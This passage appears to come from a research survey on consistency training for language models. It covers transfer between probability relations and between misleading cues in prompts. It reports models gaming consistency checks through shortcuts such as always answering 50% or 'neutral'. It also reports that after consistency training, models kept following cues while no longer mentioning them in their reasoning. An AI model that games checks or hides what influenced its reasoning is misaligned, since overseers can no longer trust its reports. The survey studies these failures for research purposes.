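| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | Pass |

The forecaster's arbitrage score is about 0.17 for But, 0.07 for Cond and 0.19 for CondCond, all well above the 0.01 threshold for failure. The forecaster can satisfy AndOr and Paraphrase without satisfying But because it gives 50% even to impossible events.

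A model that always answers 50% passes Negation and six other relations. If a developer trained on Negation and reserved those six, a model that learned to answer 50% would get a perfect score on all of them. Reserving more relations from that group would not help. Paleka and colleagues expect it to be difficult to satisfy a variety of checks without a consistent model of the world. That is plausible if the checks include But and Cond, though a large set of checks can still have an easy solution.

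A less obvious shortcut is to ignore conditions, as in the rain example. A forecaster that does this but is otherwise coherent passes eight of the ten relations, including ExpEvidence, even though that relation involves conditional probabilities. It answers F(A) to both "A given B" and "A given not B", and F(A) × F(B) + F(A) × (1 − F(B)) equals F(A). It fails Cond and CondCond, but only when the events affect one another's chances, so an evaluator needs related events to catch it. Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 possible combinations of questions for relevance and kept the 200 most relevant for each relation, which makes the events more likely to be related.

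Training does produce shortcuts of this kind. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Their consistency relations included symmetry (if the first sentence contradicts the second, the second contradicts the first) and transitivity (for example, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z). A model that always answers "neutral" violates neither relation, and the researchers report that training on the two without any labelled examples can produce such a model.

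Luz de Araujo and Roth found a sentiment model doing something similar. They had fine-tuned it on tests that compare answers before and after a change to the text, leaving out the tests with known answers. The model then gave nearly the same answer to every example within a dataset. It labelled 95% of movie reviews negative, when 47% were, but only 0.3% of the examples in the tests with known answers, when 43% were. In reading comprehension, some models extracted the first word or a full stop as their answer wherever a test only required the answer to stay the same. In one configuration, accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 84.6% to 3.8% while the pass rate on the tests stayed high.

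Separation can also fail through spillover, when optimizing a model on one measure makes measures not used in training worse at telling good models from bad ones.

### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer, a researcher trains a separate copy of the same model on each relation, then scores every copy on all the relations. The scores form a matrix, with a row for each trained relation and a column for each tested relation. The diagonal shows how well each copy does on the relation it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it does on the reserved relations. The test items should all be new, so that memorized answers do not raise the scores on the diagonal.

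The researcher also needs a control, which is another copy of the model given the same amount of training on similar data but without the reward for consistency. Without one, any side effect of further training can look like transfer. For example, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to keep its answer when a user suggested another one, then measured how much the model's answers varied across ten paraphrases of a question. The variation rose from 1.01 bits in the original model to 1.10 after training, where 0 would mean that all ten answers agreed. The control also scored 1.10, so the consistency signal made no measurable difference. A comparison with the original model alone would have suggested that the consistency training did harm.

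Ordinary training can also reduce violations. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT a second time on 5% of the labelled data, with no consistency signal, symmetry violations fell from 25.3% to 22.1% of sentence pairs. Violation scores also changed when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on outcomes alone.

Random differences between training runs can also look like transfer, so researchers usually repeat each run with several seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training data. For ten relations and three seeds, that means 30 training runs plus three for the control. The matrix has 90 cells off the diagonal, so even if there were no transfer, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag four or five of them on average. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, guarded against reading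 too much into such results by writing down their predictions before each experiment and reporting the ones that failed along with the others.

The choice of violation score can even change the direction of an effect. In the results of Chandak and colleagues, violations of the Or relation fell by 12% on the arbitrage score and rose by 28% on the frequentist score. A score can also improve because the relation applies less often. After training on symmetry and transitivity, the BERT model of Li and colleagues broke the rule about P, H and Z quoted above in 0.2% of all sentence triples, down from 1.8%. Among the triples to which the rule applied, it still broke the rule 46.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% before. The model had become much more likely to answer "neutral", so the rule seldom applied. For relations of the form "if this, then that", researchers should therefore report the violation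 rate both among all cases and among those to which the relation applies.

How the researcher extracts the model's answers also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that, for up to a fifth of prompts, the answer implied by a model's first output token (the first word or part of a word) differed from the answer it then wrote.

Where right answers exist, the matrix should have a column for accuracy. Yuan and colleagues note that moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values can make them less accurate. For example, a forecaster who gives an event 0.9 and its negation 0.4 could become consistent by moving to 0.75 and 0.25. If the event happens, 0.9 was a better forecast of it than 0.75.

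### The transfer ratio

A transfer ratio compares the gain on a reserved relation with the gain on the trained one. Both gains should be net of the control. Let V(control, j) be the control's average violation score on relation j, and V(i, j) the score of the model trained on relation i. The net gain is the share of the control's violations that the training removed:

gain(i, j) = [V(control, j) − V(i, j)] / V(control, j).

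The transfer ratio from i to j is gain(i, j) / gain(i, i). A ratio of 1 means the reserved relation improved as much as the trained one, and 0 means it did only as well as in the control. A negative ratio means training made the reserved relation worse.

Using shares puts relations with different starting points on the same scale. Before training, Chandak and colleagues' small model had an average arbitrage score of 0.043 on Negation but only 0.010 on Consequence. Training could reduce the Consequence score by at most 0.010, so comparing raw reductions would have understated the transfer from Negation to Consequence.

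The ratio is unreliable when the trained relation has hardly improved, because the denominator is then close to zero. Gupta and colleagues had this problem with a different ratio, which compared how much training reduced the influence of correct hints and of misleading hints. The ratio was 3.55 for one model, far higher than for the others, because training had barely reduced the influence of misleading hints.

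Some published ratios don't compare improvements. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tests whether a model's internal representations respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording. It divides the final score on kinds of paraphrase withheld from training by the final score on kinds used in training. The ratio was often above 1 when the withheld kinds were questions and passive sentences, but between about 0.60 and 0.69 when they were simplified and wordy versions. It could be close to 1 without any transfer if the representations handled both kinds equally well before training.

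### A worked example

The numbers in this matrix are invented. Each row is a model, and each cell gives its average violation score, with the transfer ratio in parentheses. Before any of this training, the model scored 0.050 on each of the four relations and had a Brier score of 0.200.

| Trained on | Negation | AndOr | But | Cond | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.190 |
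| Negation | 0.008 | 0.012 (0.88) | 0.060 (−0.63) | 0.056 (−0.50) | 0.225 |
| AndOr | 0.039 (0.03) | 0.008 | 0.041 (−0.03) | 0.040 (0.00) | 0.190 |
| But | 0.016 (0.75) | 0.010 (0.94) | 0.008 | 0.041 (−0.03) | 0.189 |
| Cond | 0.024 (0.50) | 0.022 (0.56) | 0.020 (0.63) | 0.008 | 0.175 |

For example, the model trained on Negation has a Negation score of 0.008, compared with 0.040 for the control, so the training removed 80% of the violations. It removed 70% on AndOr, so the ratio is 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88.

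The same model got worse on But and Cond, and its Brier score moved towards 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to move its answers towards 50%. A researcher who had reserved only AndOr would have seen what looked like strong transfer and missed this.

Training on AndOr improved AndOr and nothing else. Without the control, the model would seem to have improved on Negation as well, from 0.050 to 0.039, and the transfer ratio would be about 0.26. The training did not transfer to But, even though AndOr entails But for a forecaster who treats paraphrases alike and gives impossible events a probability of 0. If the model meets those two conditions, it has learned AndOr only for the kinds of item in its training data.

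Training on But produced a ratio of 0.94 for AndOr, the highest in the matrix, and a high ratio for Negation. Cond and accuracy hardly changed. Since But and Paraphrase entail AndOr and Negation, this pattern suggests that the model learned But thoroughly and applies it to new questions, but it isn't evidence of wider coherence.

The Cond row has lower ratios but is better evidence of general coherence. Cond does not entail any of the other three relations, so the gains in this row do not follow from it logically. For example, a forecaster who squares a set of coherent probabilities still satisfies Cond, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. But this forecaster gives heads and tails of a fair coin 25% each, which violates Negation, and it violates AndOr and But as well. Always answering 50% would not produce the gains either, since that fails both Cond and But. The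 Brier score also improved.

The three transfer ratios average 0.55 in the But row and 0.56 in the Cond row. Reporting only these averages would make the two results look equally good.

### Two explanations for high transfer

High transfer means that scores improve on relations the developer never trained on. This can happen because training has made the model's beliefs fit together better, so that it answers different questions from the same picture of the world, or because training has taught it a shortcut that works on both the trained and the reserved relations.

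A reserved relation helps separate these explanations only if coherent models pass it more often than models that use a shortcut. Suppose that 30% of models trained on Negation become coherent and 70% learn to answer 50%. If 95% of both groups pass AndOr, a pass leaves the probability of coherence at 30%. If 90% of the coherent models and only 5% of the others pass But, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability to about 89%. Before training, a researcher can list the shortcuts that would satisfy the trained relation and choose reserved relations that those shortcuts fail.

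The researcher can also check the answers themselves for a shortcut. Gupta and colleagues trained models to resist misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and tested them on kinds of hint not in the training data. On one model, one training method seemed to transfer better than the others. But the trained model answered D to 54% of questions even without a hint, and a model that usually answers D will seldom switch to another letter because of a hint. The researchers then adjusted the original model's answers so that each letter came up about as often as in the trained model, and used this as the baseline. Most of the method's advantage disappeared.

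A similar baseline would work for forecasts. The researcher could move all the control's forecasts towards 50% until their average distance from it matched the trained model's. If the adjusted control did just as well on the reserved relations, the shift towards 50% would be enough to explain the transfer. The shift can be useful, since it makes an overconfident forecaster more accurate, and the accuracy column helps to show whether it did so here.

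However, accuracy does not reveal every shortcut. The BERT model of Li and colleagues nearly doubled its use of "neutral" on unlabelled sentence pairs without losing accuracy on the labelled test sets. The researchers attribute this to the design of those sets, in which the three answers are about equally common, whereas most pairs of real sentences are unrelated. Similarly, a forecaster that ignores conditions can be perfectly accurate on unconditional questions and make mistakes only on conditional questions about events that affect each other.

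## Does optimizing one logical relation improve the others?

Paleka and colleagues have come closest to measuring a transfer matrix. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, corrects a language model's forecasts to better fit a chosen relation. They scored the corrected forecasts on all ten relations and on accuracy. Consistency improved on the relations the program targeted, but results on the others were mixed, and some became much worse. Other researchers have changed models' weights instead, but they have mostly tested the models on new facts or questions rather than new relations.

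### How ArbitrageForecaster works

Suppose the program targets the negation relation, and a user asks whether a bill will pass. The program has a language model write the negated question, whether the bill will fail to pass, and puts both questions to the forecaster separately. It then solves the betting problem behind the arbitrage score to get a coherent pair of probabilities, and returns only the probability that the bill will pass. If the forecaster gives 0.5 to passing and 0.6 to failing, the program returns 0.45.

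This does not make the program's own answers coherent, because it corrects its answer to each question using a different set of related questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, the program combines 0.5 and 0.6 and answers about 0.55. When asked the first paraphrase, it paraphrases it again, combines 0.6 and 0.7, and answers about 0.65. The two answers should be equal, but they are as far apart as before.

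Applying the program to its own output brings them closer. For paraphrases, each correction averages the log odds of two answers, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). After r rounds, the answer F_r to a question x is given by

log odds F_r(x) = (1/2^r) × Σ C(r, i) × log odds F(x_i), summed over i from 0 to r.

Here F is the original forecaster, x_0 is the question, x_i is its i-th successive paraphrase, and C(r, i) is the binomial coefficient. The weights are 1 : 2 : 1 after two rounds and 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1 after four. With more rounds, the answers to a question and its paraphrase depend on almost the same forecasts in almost the same proportions.

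Paleka and colleagues prove that if the repeated corrections settle on values strictly between 0 and 1 for every question, the violation score on the targeted relation tends to zero. The proof assumes that the program and the evaluator build the same related questions. This assumption is realistic for Negation and Paraphrase, which need only the original question, but the other relations need further events, and the program and the evaluator would normally use different ones. Negation should be the easiest to fix, since the negation of a negation is usually close to the original question.

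Yuan and colleagues tested a correction that adjusts a group of related forecasts together, changing them only as much as needed to satisfy every relation. Applied to forecasts from GPT-5.1, it improved the Brier score by 2.8%. When they instead asked GPT-5.1 to revise the forecasts to satisfy the relations, the violations also disappeared, but the Brier score worsened by 4.0%.

ArbitrageForecaster takes 49 calls to a language model to correct one forecast for all ten relations, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model, so they tested only four versions, all on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Three of them targeted Negation, Paraphrase, or both, with up to four rounds. The fourth targeted ExpEvidence, which relates a forecast to the forecasts that would be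 made if some other event did or did not happen. This version corrected the same forecast up to four times in a row, each time with a new event.

### What improved and what got worse

The table shows average violation scores on the news questions before correction and after four rounds. The headings of the last four columns give the relation that the program targeted.

| Score on | Before | Negation | Paraphrase | Both | ExpEvidence |
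|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| AndOr | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
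| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Average | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version improved the relation it targeted. Targeting Negation cut the share of failed negation items from 43% to 9%, and targeting Paraphrase cut failed paraphrase items from 27% to 3%. Targeting both reduced failures on each at least as much as targeting that one alone. ExpEvidence improved least, with failures falling from 27% to 20%.

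Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy or the relations they did not target. The clearest evidence is in the Negation column, where inconsistency scores roughly doubled for AndOr, But and Cond and rose almost sixfold for And, while the forecasts became less accurate. With the uncorrected forecaster as the control, the transfer ratio from Negation is about 0.7 for Paraphrase but −1.25 for Cond.

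The five relations that got worse in this column all include a question about several things being true together, such as "A and B" or "B but not A", while the five that improved do not. This may be because the model gave too little probability to the negations of these questions. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.2 and "not A" 0.8, but gives "A and B" 0.1 and "not both A and B" 0.5. The program leaves A at 0.2 and raises "A and B" to 0.25. The answers now satisfy Negation, but "A and B" is now more likely than A, which violates And. A general shift towards 50% would not explain the pattern, because it would tend to improve And and AndOr.

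The ExpEvidence column is an exception to the paper's conclusion. The average score fell on all nine other relations, and the Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.173. However, the share of failed negation items rose from 43% to 53%, so those violations became more common but smaller on average. A shift towards 50% could not easily explain the overall improvement, since But, Cond and CondCond also improved. Paleka and colleagues had expected broad gains because each correction makes the forecast account for another event. They judged that their results did not clearly confirm this, and proposed comparing their method with a model that simply reasons about the same related questions before answering.

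The gains may also come mostly from the way ArbitrageForecaster combines several answers, which cancels some of their random errors, rather than from the logical relation. A suitable control would be to ask the same question several times and average the answers, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-5.1. Averaging ten answers improved the Brier score by 6.6%, almost the same as the 6.5% improvement from four ExpEvidence corrections. It also reduced the squared error on negation by 76%, although the procedure did not require the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to one.

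How much averaging helps depends on the model. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from the open model GPT-OSS-120B and found only modest gains in coherence, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Without a similar measurement for GPT-4o mini, we can't tell how much of the ExpEvidence result comes from averaging.

A more basic reason not to generalize from this experiment to training is that ArbitrageForecaster never changes the model's weights, so the model cannot learn something from negation and apply it to And. When an evaluator tests the And relation, the program corrects its answers to "A", "B" and "A and B" separately, without comparing them. A reserved relation can therefore improve only if the separate corrections happen to make the forecasts more consistent with one another. A model whose weights change could, at least in principle,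 learn to derive all its answers from the same picture of events.

GPT-4o mini also gave its forecasts without writing out any reasoning. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning can make models much more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across logical reformulations, such as double negations, only 60.3% of the time. Reasoning raised its consistency to 85.4%. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%, and it was almost as consistent on its weakest logical reformulation as on a simple change to the passive voice. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap between those two was 26 percentage points. Correcting one logical relation might therefore disturb the others less in a model that reasons first than in one that answers immediately.

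### Training on facts that imply other facts

Early attempts to train language models for logical consistency mostly optimized one kind of relation at a time. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) had a model answer questions, then separately judge its own answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the cases where answer and judgement agreed, and repeated the process with the resulting model. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it trains only for agreement between a model's answers and its judgements of them.

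*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trained a model with a penalty for breaking logical constraints between facts, such as the rule that every bird is an animal. The model became more consistent and more factually accurate, even on entities absent from training. When trained on only 5–10% of the facts, it also did better than an ordinarily fine-tuned model on unseen facts that followed from others. This is evidence that a constraint can carry over to new items, but not that learning one kind of constraint helps with another.

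In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) examined more closely when a model learns the consequences of a rule. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, in which each action leads from any state to exactly one other state. In one world, moving left and moving right undo each other, so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right leads from state 1 to state 2. They trained models on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the other 5%, which they chose so that each could be deduced from the rule and the training data. The models had to infer the rule itself from the training examples.

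The researchers compared two ways of training on the same two-step paths. In next-state training, the model receives the state reached after the first action before it predicts the result of the second. In compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the two actions, so it has to infer the state in between.

Detkov and Thomson tested four types of neural network on three rules: actions that undo each other, actions that give the same result in either order, and pairs of actions that are equivalent to a third. After compositional training, the networks got 96% of the reserved transitions right on average. After next-state training, they did no better than chance, although they had learned the training transitions. Making the networks larger or training them for longer did not help.

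Detkov and Thomson attribute the difference to whether the model has to combine actions. A model that is given the middle state can predict each step by recalling a single transition, so it can learn every action separately. If the middle state is hidden, the model has to combine two actions, which encourages it to represent how they are related.

They then fine-tuned language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people from the database Wikidata. A next-state sentence read "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and its compositional counterpart read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts. To test a reserved fact, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence and checked which person's name it ranked as most likely to come next.

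| Rule | Example | Next-state phrasing | Compositional phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | If B is A's successor, A is B's predecessor | About 1% | 45% |
| Composition | A parent's parent is a grandparent | About 1% | 73% |
| Converse | If B is A's parent, A is B's child | Not learned | Not learned |

The converse rule is harder than the inverse rule because a parent can have several children, so going from a child to a parent and back may lead to a sibling. Detkov and Thomson tested this effect in artificial family trees. After compositional training, accuracy was 99% when every parent had exactly one child. It fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% or less when that chance was 75% or higher.

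The composition result is partly due to a shortcut. A model that has read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" only needs to learn that "grandparent" means "parent's parent". In an artificial world with the same kind of rule, removing the paths that allowed this shortcut lowered accuracy on the reserved facts from 92% to 50%. The models could therefore apply the rule without the shortcut, but much less reliably.

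A similar problem arose when the researchers trained models to predict what a moving agent would see in a simulated 3D environment. Next-state training seemed to work about half the time, but shifting the pixels of the current image and picking the most similar view was right more than 40% of the time. When the models had to identify the next state directly, without predicting an image, next-state training did no better than chance, while compositional training reached 94% and 98% on the two rules tested.

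These experiments reserved consequences of a rule that was present in the training data, so they did not measure transfer from one relation to another. They do bear on how much transfer to expect when one relation entails another. As shown earlier, AndOr follows from But and Paraphrase, but a model benefits from this only if it can combine several things it has learned. Detkov and Thomson measured that ability by counting the rounds of inference needed to derive each reserved transition, where later rounds build on the results of earlier ones. A transformer (the type of network used in most language models) trained on two-step paths had the following accuracy:

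| Rounds of inference needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |

Training on four-step paths raised accuracy to 95% for transitions that needed two rounds. Training on one logical relation may likewise improve the others much less than the logical links between them would allow, and the improvement may depend on whether training makes the model combine facts or only recall them.

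Success with one rule also did not guarantee success with another. Models given compositional training never learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the starting state, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole loop. Each artificial world had its own models, so the study does not show whether a model that has learned one rule learns the next one more easily.

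*Position* (2026) argues for optimizing language models directly for self-consistency and describes a training objective that researchers could use to fill in a transfer matrix. The formula includes a variable for the relation between the answers, which researchers could set to logical entailment in one run and equivalence in another.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding coherence across a whole set of events at once. Their results give some reason to think models could learn this. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts did not reliably fit together when it answered the questions one at a time, but its incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one query.

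### Training on outcomes and measuring consistency

Another approach is to train a forecaster only on what happened and then measure its consistency, so that every relation is a reserved one. Chandak and colleagues did this with their small model, and the effect varied widely between relations:

| Relation | Change in arbitrage score after training on outcomes |
|---|---|
| And | −75% |
| Consequence | −67% |
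| Paraphrase | −33% |
| But | −31% |
| AndOr | −25% |
| ExpEvidence | −18% |
| Cond | −15% |
| Or | −12% |
| CondCond | −3% |
| Negation | +46% |

This is almost the reverse of ArbitrageForecaster's result, where targeting Negation improved Negation and worsened And. The training questions may have contributed. About 52,000 asked for a name or another short answer, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and only about 2,000 asked for the probability of a yes-or-no event. All ten consistency checks use yes-or-no questions, and the model got little practice comparing an event with its negation. Cond and CondCond improved only slightly, even though these relations had the strongest links to accuracy when Paleka and colleagues compared different models. Becoming more accurate does not necessarily make a model more consistent on the relations that best distinguish accurate models from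 inaccurate ones.

Yuan and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. GPT-5.1 first answers a question and several related ones, giving its reasoning each time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the answers and reasoning and revises each forecast. The researchers trained the smaller model on three goals with about equal weight: accuracy on the original questions, consistency within each group of related questions, and staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts. The consistency goal covered negation, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nested events, in which one event implies the next. The researchers also trained versions with parts of the system removed. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts on new questions, and lower is better throughout.

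| Method | Brier score | Negation error | Exclusive-outcomes error | Nested-events error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| No consistency goal | −10% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
| Ten answers to the same question, trained to agree | −9% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
| Average of ten answers, no training | −7% | −76% | −21% | −53% |

Without the consistency goal, training for accuracy still removed about half of the negation error and two thirds of the error on exclusive outcomes, and the forecasts were about as accurate as with it. However, the model had access to GPT-5.1's answers to the related questions while it revised each forecast. Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that consistency might improve much less in a model that answers each question separately.

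The version in the third row comes closest to testing relations left out of training. Its model was given ten separate GPT-5.1 answers to the same question, never related questions together, and its consistency goal rewarded only agreement among its ten revised forecasts. The researchers then measured consistency on negation, exclusive outcomes and nested events, none of which that goal had included. All three improved substantially, which at first looks like strong transfer.

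The last row makes that interpretation doubtful. Averaging ten answers without any training reduced the errors on negation and nested events by slightly more. Only the error on exclusive outcomes fell further with training, by 57% compared with 21%. Even that difference may come from learning to be accurate, since this version was also trained on outcomes. Isolating the effect of the agreement goal would require training the same model on the same ten answers without rewarding agreement.

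## Does learning to ignore one misleading cue carry over to others?

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds, "I think the answer is B." If the user is only guessing, the remark is not evidence, and the model should answer as it would have without it. This is an invariance relation, which means that two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue should get the same answer. Language models often violate it, and they may give a plausible argument for B without mentioning the user's remark.

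If each kind of misleading cue counts as a separate relation, researchers can train a model to ignore one kind and test it on the others. They have tested transfer between cues more directly than transfer between the laws of probability. In the cue experiments, they changed the model's weights, held out several cues and, in the best studies, also trained a control.

### Training on answers given without the cue

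James Chua, Edward Rees and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any cue, and save the reasoning and answer it writes.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that B is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the saved reasoning and answer when it sees the question with the cue.

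The training doesn't require known correct answers, because the target is the model's own answer without the cue. If that answer was wrong, the model is trained to give the same wrong answer with the cue. The cue points to a randomly chosen option, so it is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, which is also a way of being influenced.

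The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general behaviour. The only cue in training was a suggested answer, but it appeared in 64 wordings and at various places in the prompt. A control model received the same amount of training on its own responses to questions without cues. The researchers then tested both models on the suggested-answer cue and on eight cues left out of training, using questions from datasets not used in training.

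The violation score, the biased reasoning rate, is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it than when there is no cue. The rate fell from 23% to 3% on the trained cue (an 86% reduction) and from an average of 43% to 27% on the reserved cues (a 37% reduction). The control's rates also fell, by 28% on the trained cue and 12% on the reserved ones.

Compared with the control, consistency training therefore removed a further 58% of the original bias on the trained cue and a further 25% on the reserved cues. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a transfer ratio of 0.25/0.58, or about 0.43. The ratio is about 0.35 under the earlier definition, which measures both gains as shares of the control's bias. The table uses that definition. "Bias left" is the share of the original model's bias that remained after training.

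| Cue | What the model sees | Bias left, control | Bias left, consistency training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer (trained) | A user suggests an option | 0.72 | 0.14 | |
| Wrong Few-Shot | The same question as an earlier example, with a wrong answer | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Are You Sure? | A user questions the model's correct answer | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Distractor Fact | Trivia about one option, such as where its first letter comes in the alphabet | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
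| Squares | Examples with a black square beside each right answer, then a question with the square beside a wrong one | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which good bets won and bad ones lost, then a bet whose outcome is misleading | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Post Hoc | A wrong answer that the model has supposedly already given | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Argument | Someone's reasoning in favour of a wrong option | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
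| Positional Bias | Two texts to compare, shown in either order | 0.94 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The eight ratios average 0.42. The pooled figure of 0.35 is lower because it gives more weight to the cues that influenced the original model most. The strongest cue was Argument, where transfer was poor.

Chua and his co-authors found no obvious pattern in the spread of results. They thought Post Hoc and Wrong Few-Shot were perhaps the most similar to a suggested answer, since both contain text stating that a particular option is correct. Yet training removed most of the bias from one and only about a quarter from the other. They offered explanations for the two weakest results. An argument may mislead the model by giving it flawed steps to copy, while the other cues may draw it towards an option. Positional Bias adds no text that the model could learn to ignore, and it has no clean version to train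 on because the two texts must appear in some order.

Much of the transfer depended on variety in the training data. The share of bias left on the reserved cues was 0.63 after training on the full set of wordings of the suggested answer, 0.80 after training on a single wording, and 0.88 for the control. Using a single wording cut the gain over the control from 0.25 to 0.08. A developer who trained on one wording and saw little transfer could wrongly conclude that the method works only for the trained cue.

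Training only on examples without reasoning also reduced bias on the reserved cues by 30% when the model reasoned before answering. When the training data included reasoning, GPT-3.5 argued coherently for the wrong answer that the cue favoured in 15.1% of its responses to questions from the exam MMLU, down from 27.2% before training. Accuracy on questions without cues was 61.5%, close to the control's 61.1% and slightly below the original model's 62.9%.

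### Fewer mentions of the cue

The saved reasoning never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it without seeing one. During fine-tuning, a response such as "the user thinks it is B, so I will choose B" therefore differs from the target both in following the cue and in mentioning it. The model can reduce the loss by learning not to mention the cue, even if it still follows it.

The original study gave a hint of this. The researchers read 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue and found that models mentioned only two of the cues. For the trained cue, the original model and the control each did so in 4% of these responses, and the consistency-trained model never did. These percentages are too small to prove much.

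Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* and proposed rate-matching consistency training as an alternative. This method compares how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue, and rewards responses that bring the two rates closer together. It does not directly constrain the model's reasoning.

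For each training question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let p be the share that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p_ref the share when it is absent. A response to the prompt with the cue then earns

reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. When the rates match, both rewards are zero.

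Imran and his co-authors compared this with bias-augmented training on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. The trained cue was an argument for a wrong option, which had been a reserved cue in the 2024 study. They tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder than the training data, using the trained cue and five reserved ones. Each method had a control trained on two copies of the prompt without a cue. The researchers measured how often models mentioned a cue only on questions where adding it had switched the answer to the cued option.

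| What they measured | Bias-augmented training | Rate-matching training |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell in both models, and by more | Fell in both models |
| Following the reserved cues, on average | Fell in Llama, with no clear change in GPT OSS | Fell in both models |
| Mentioning the trained cue | Fell substantially in both models | Fell in GPT OSS only |
| Mentioning the reserved cues, on average | Fell substantially in both models | Did not fall in Llama, rose in GPT OSS |

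After bias-augmented training, Llama followed both the trained cue and the reserved cues less often. But when a cue did still change its answer, Llama was less likely to mention the cue in its reasoning, and this was also true of cues that were not in the training data. An evaluator who measured only how often Llama followed cues would have missed this and counted the training as a success. In GPT OSS, the tendency to leave out the cue transferred to the reserved cues even though resistance to cues, on average, did not. The average was poor mainly because the model followed Post Hoc, the only reserved cue that involved a conversation of several turns, more often after training.

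Part of the fall in mentions could come from how switches were measured. The researchers sampled one response with the cue and one without, so some answers switched by chance, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that did not influence it. If training removes switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches are due to chance, so a smaller share mention the cue. This cannot easily explain the results for the reserved cues in GPT OSS, where bias-augmented training reduced mentions without clearly reducing switches. The control model for bias-augmented training also mentioned cues about as often as the original model, which suggests that the consistency objective caused the fall.

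Rate-matching needed only 64 training questions, while bias-augmented training needed at least 2,000 to have a clear effect. But rate-matching used 256 responses per question, which meant generating more than 16,000 responses. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep mentioning the cue. If nearly every response that mentions a cue also follows it, penalizing responses that follow the cue also penalizes mentioning it. That may be why GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often even under rate-matching.

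### Matching internal activity

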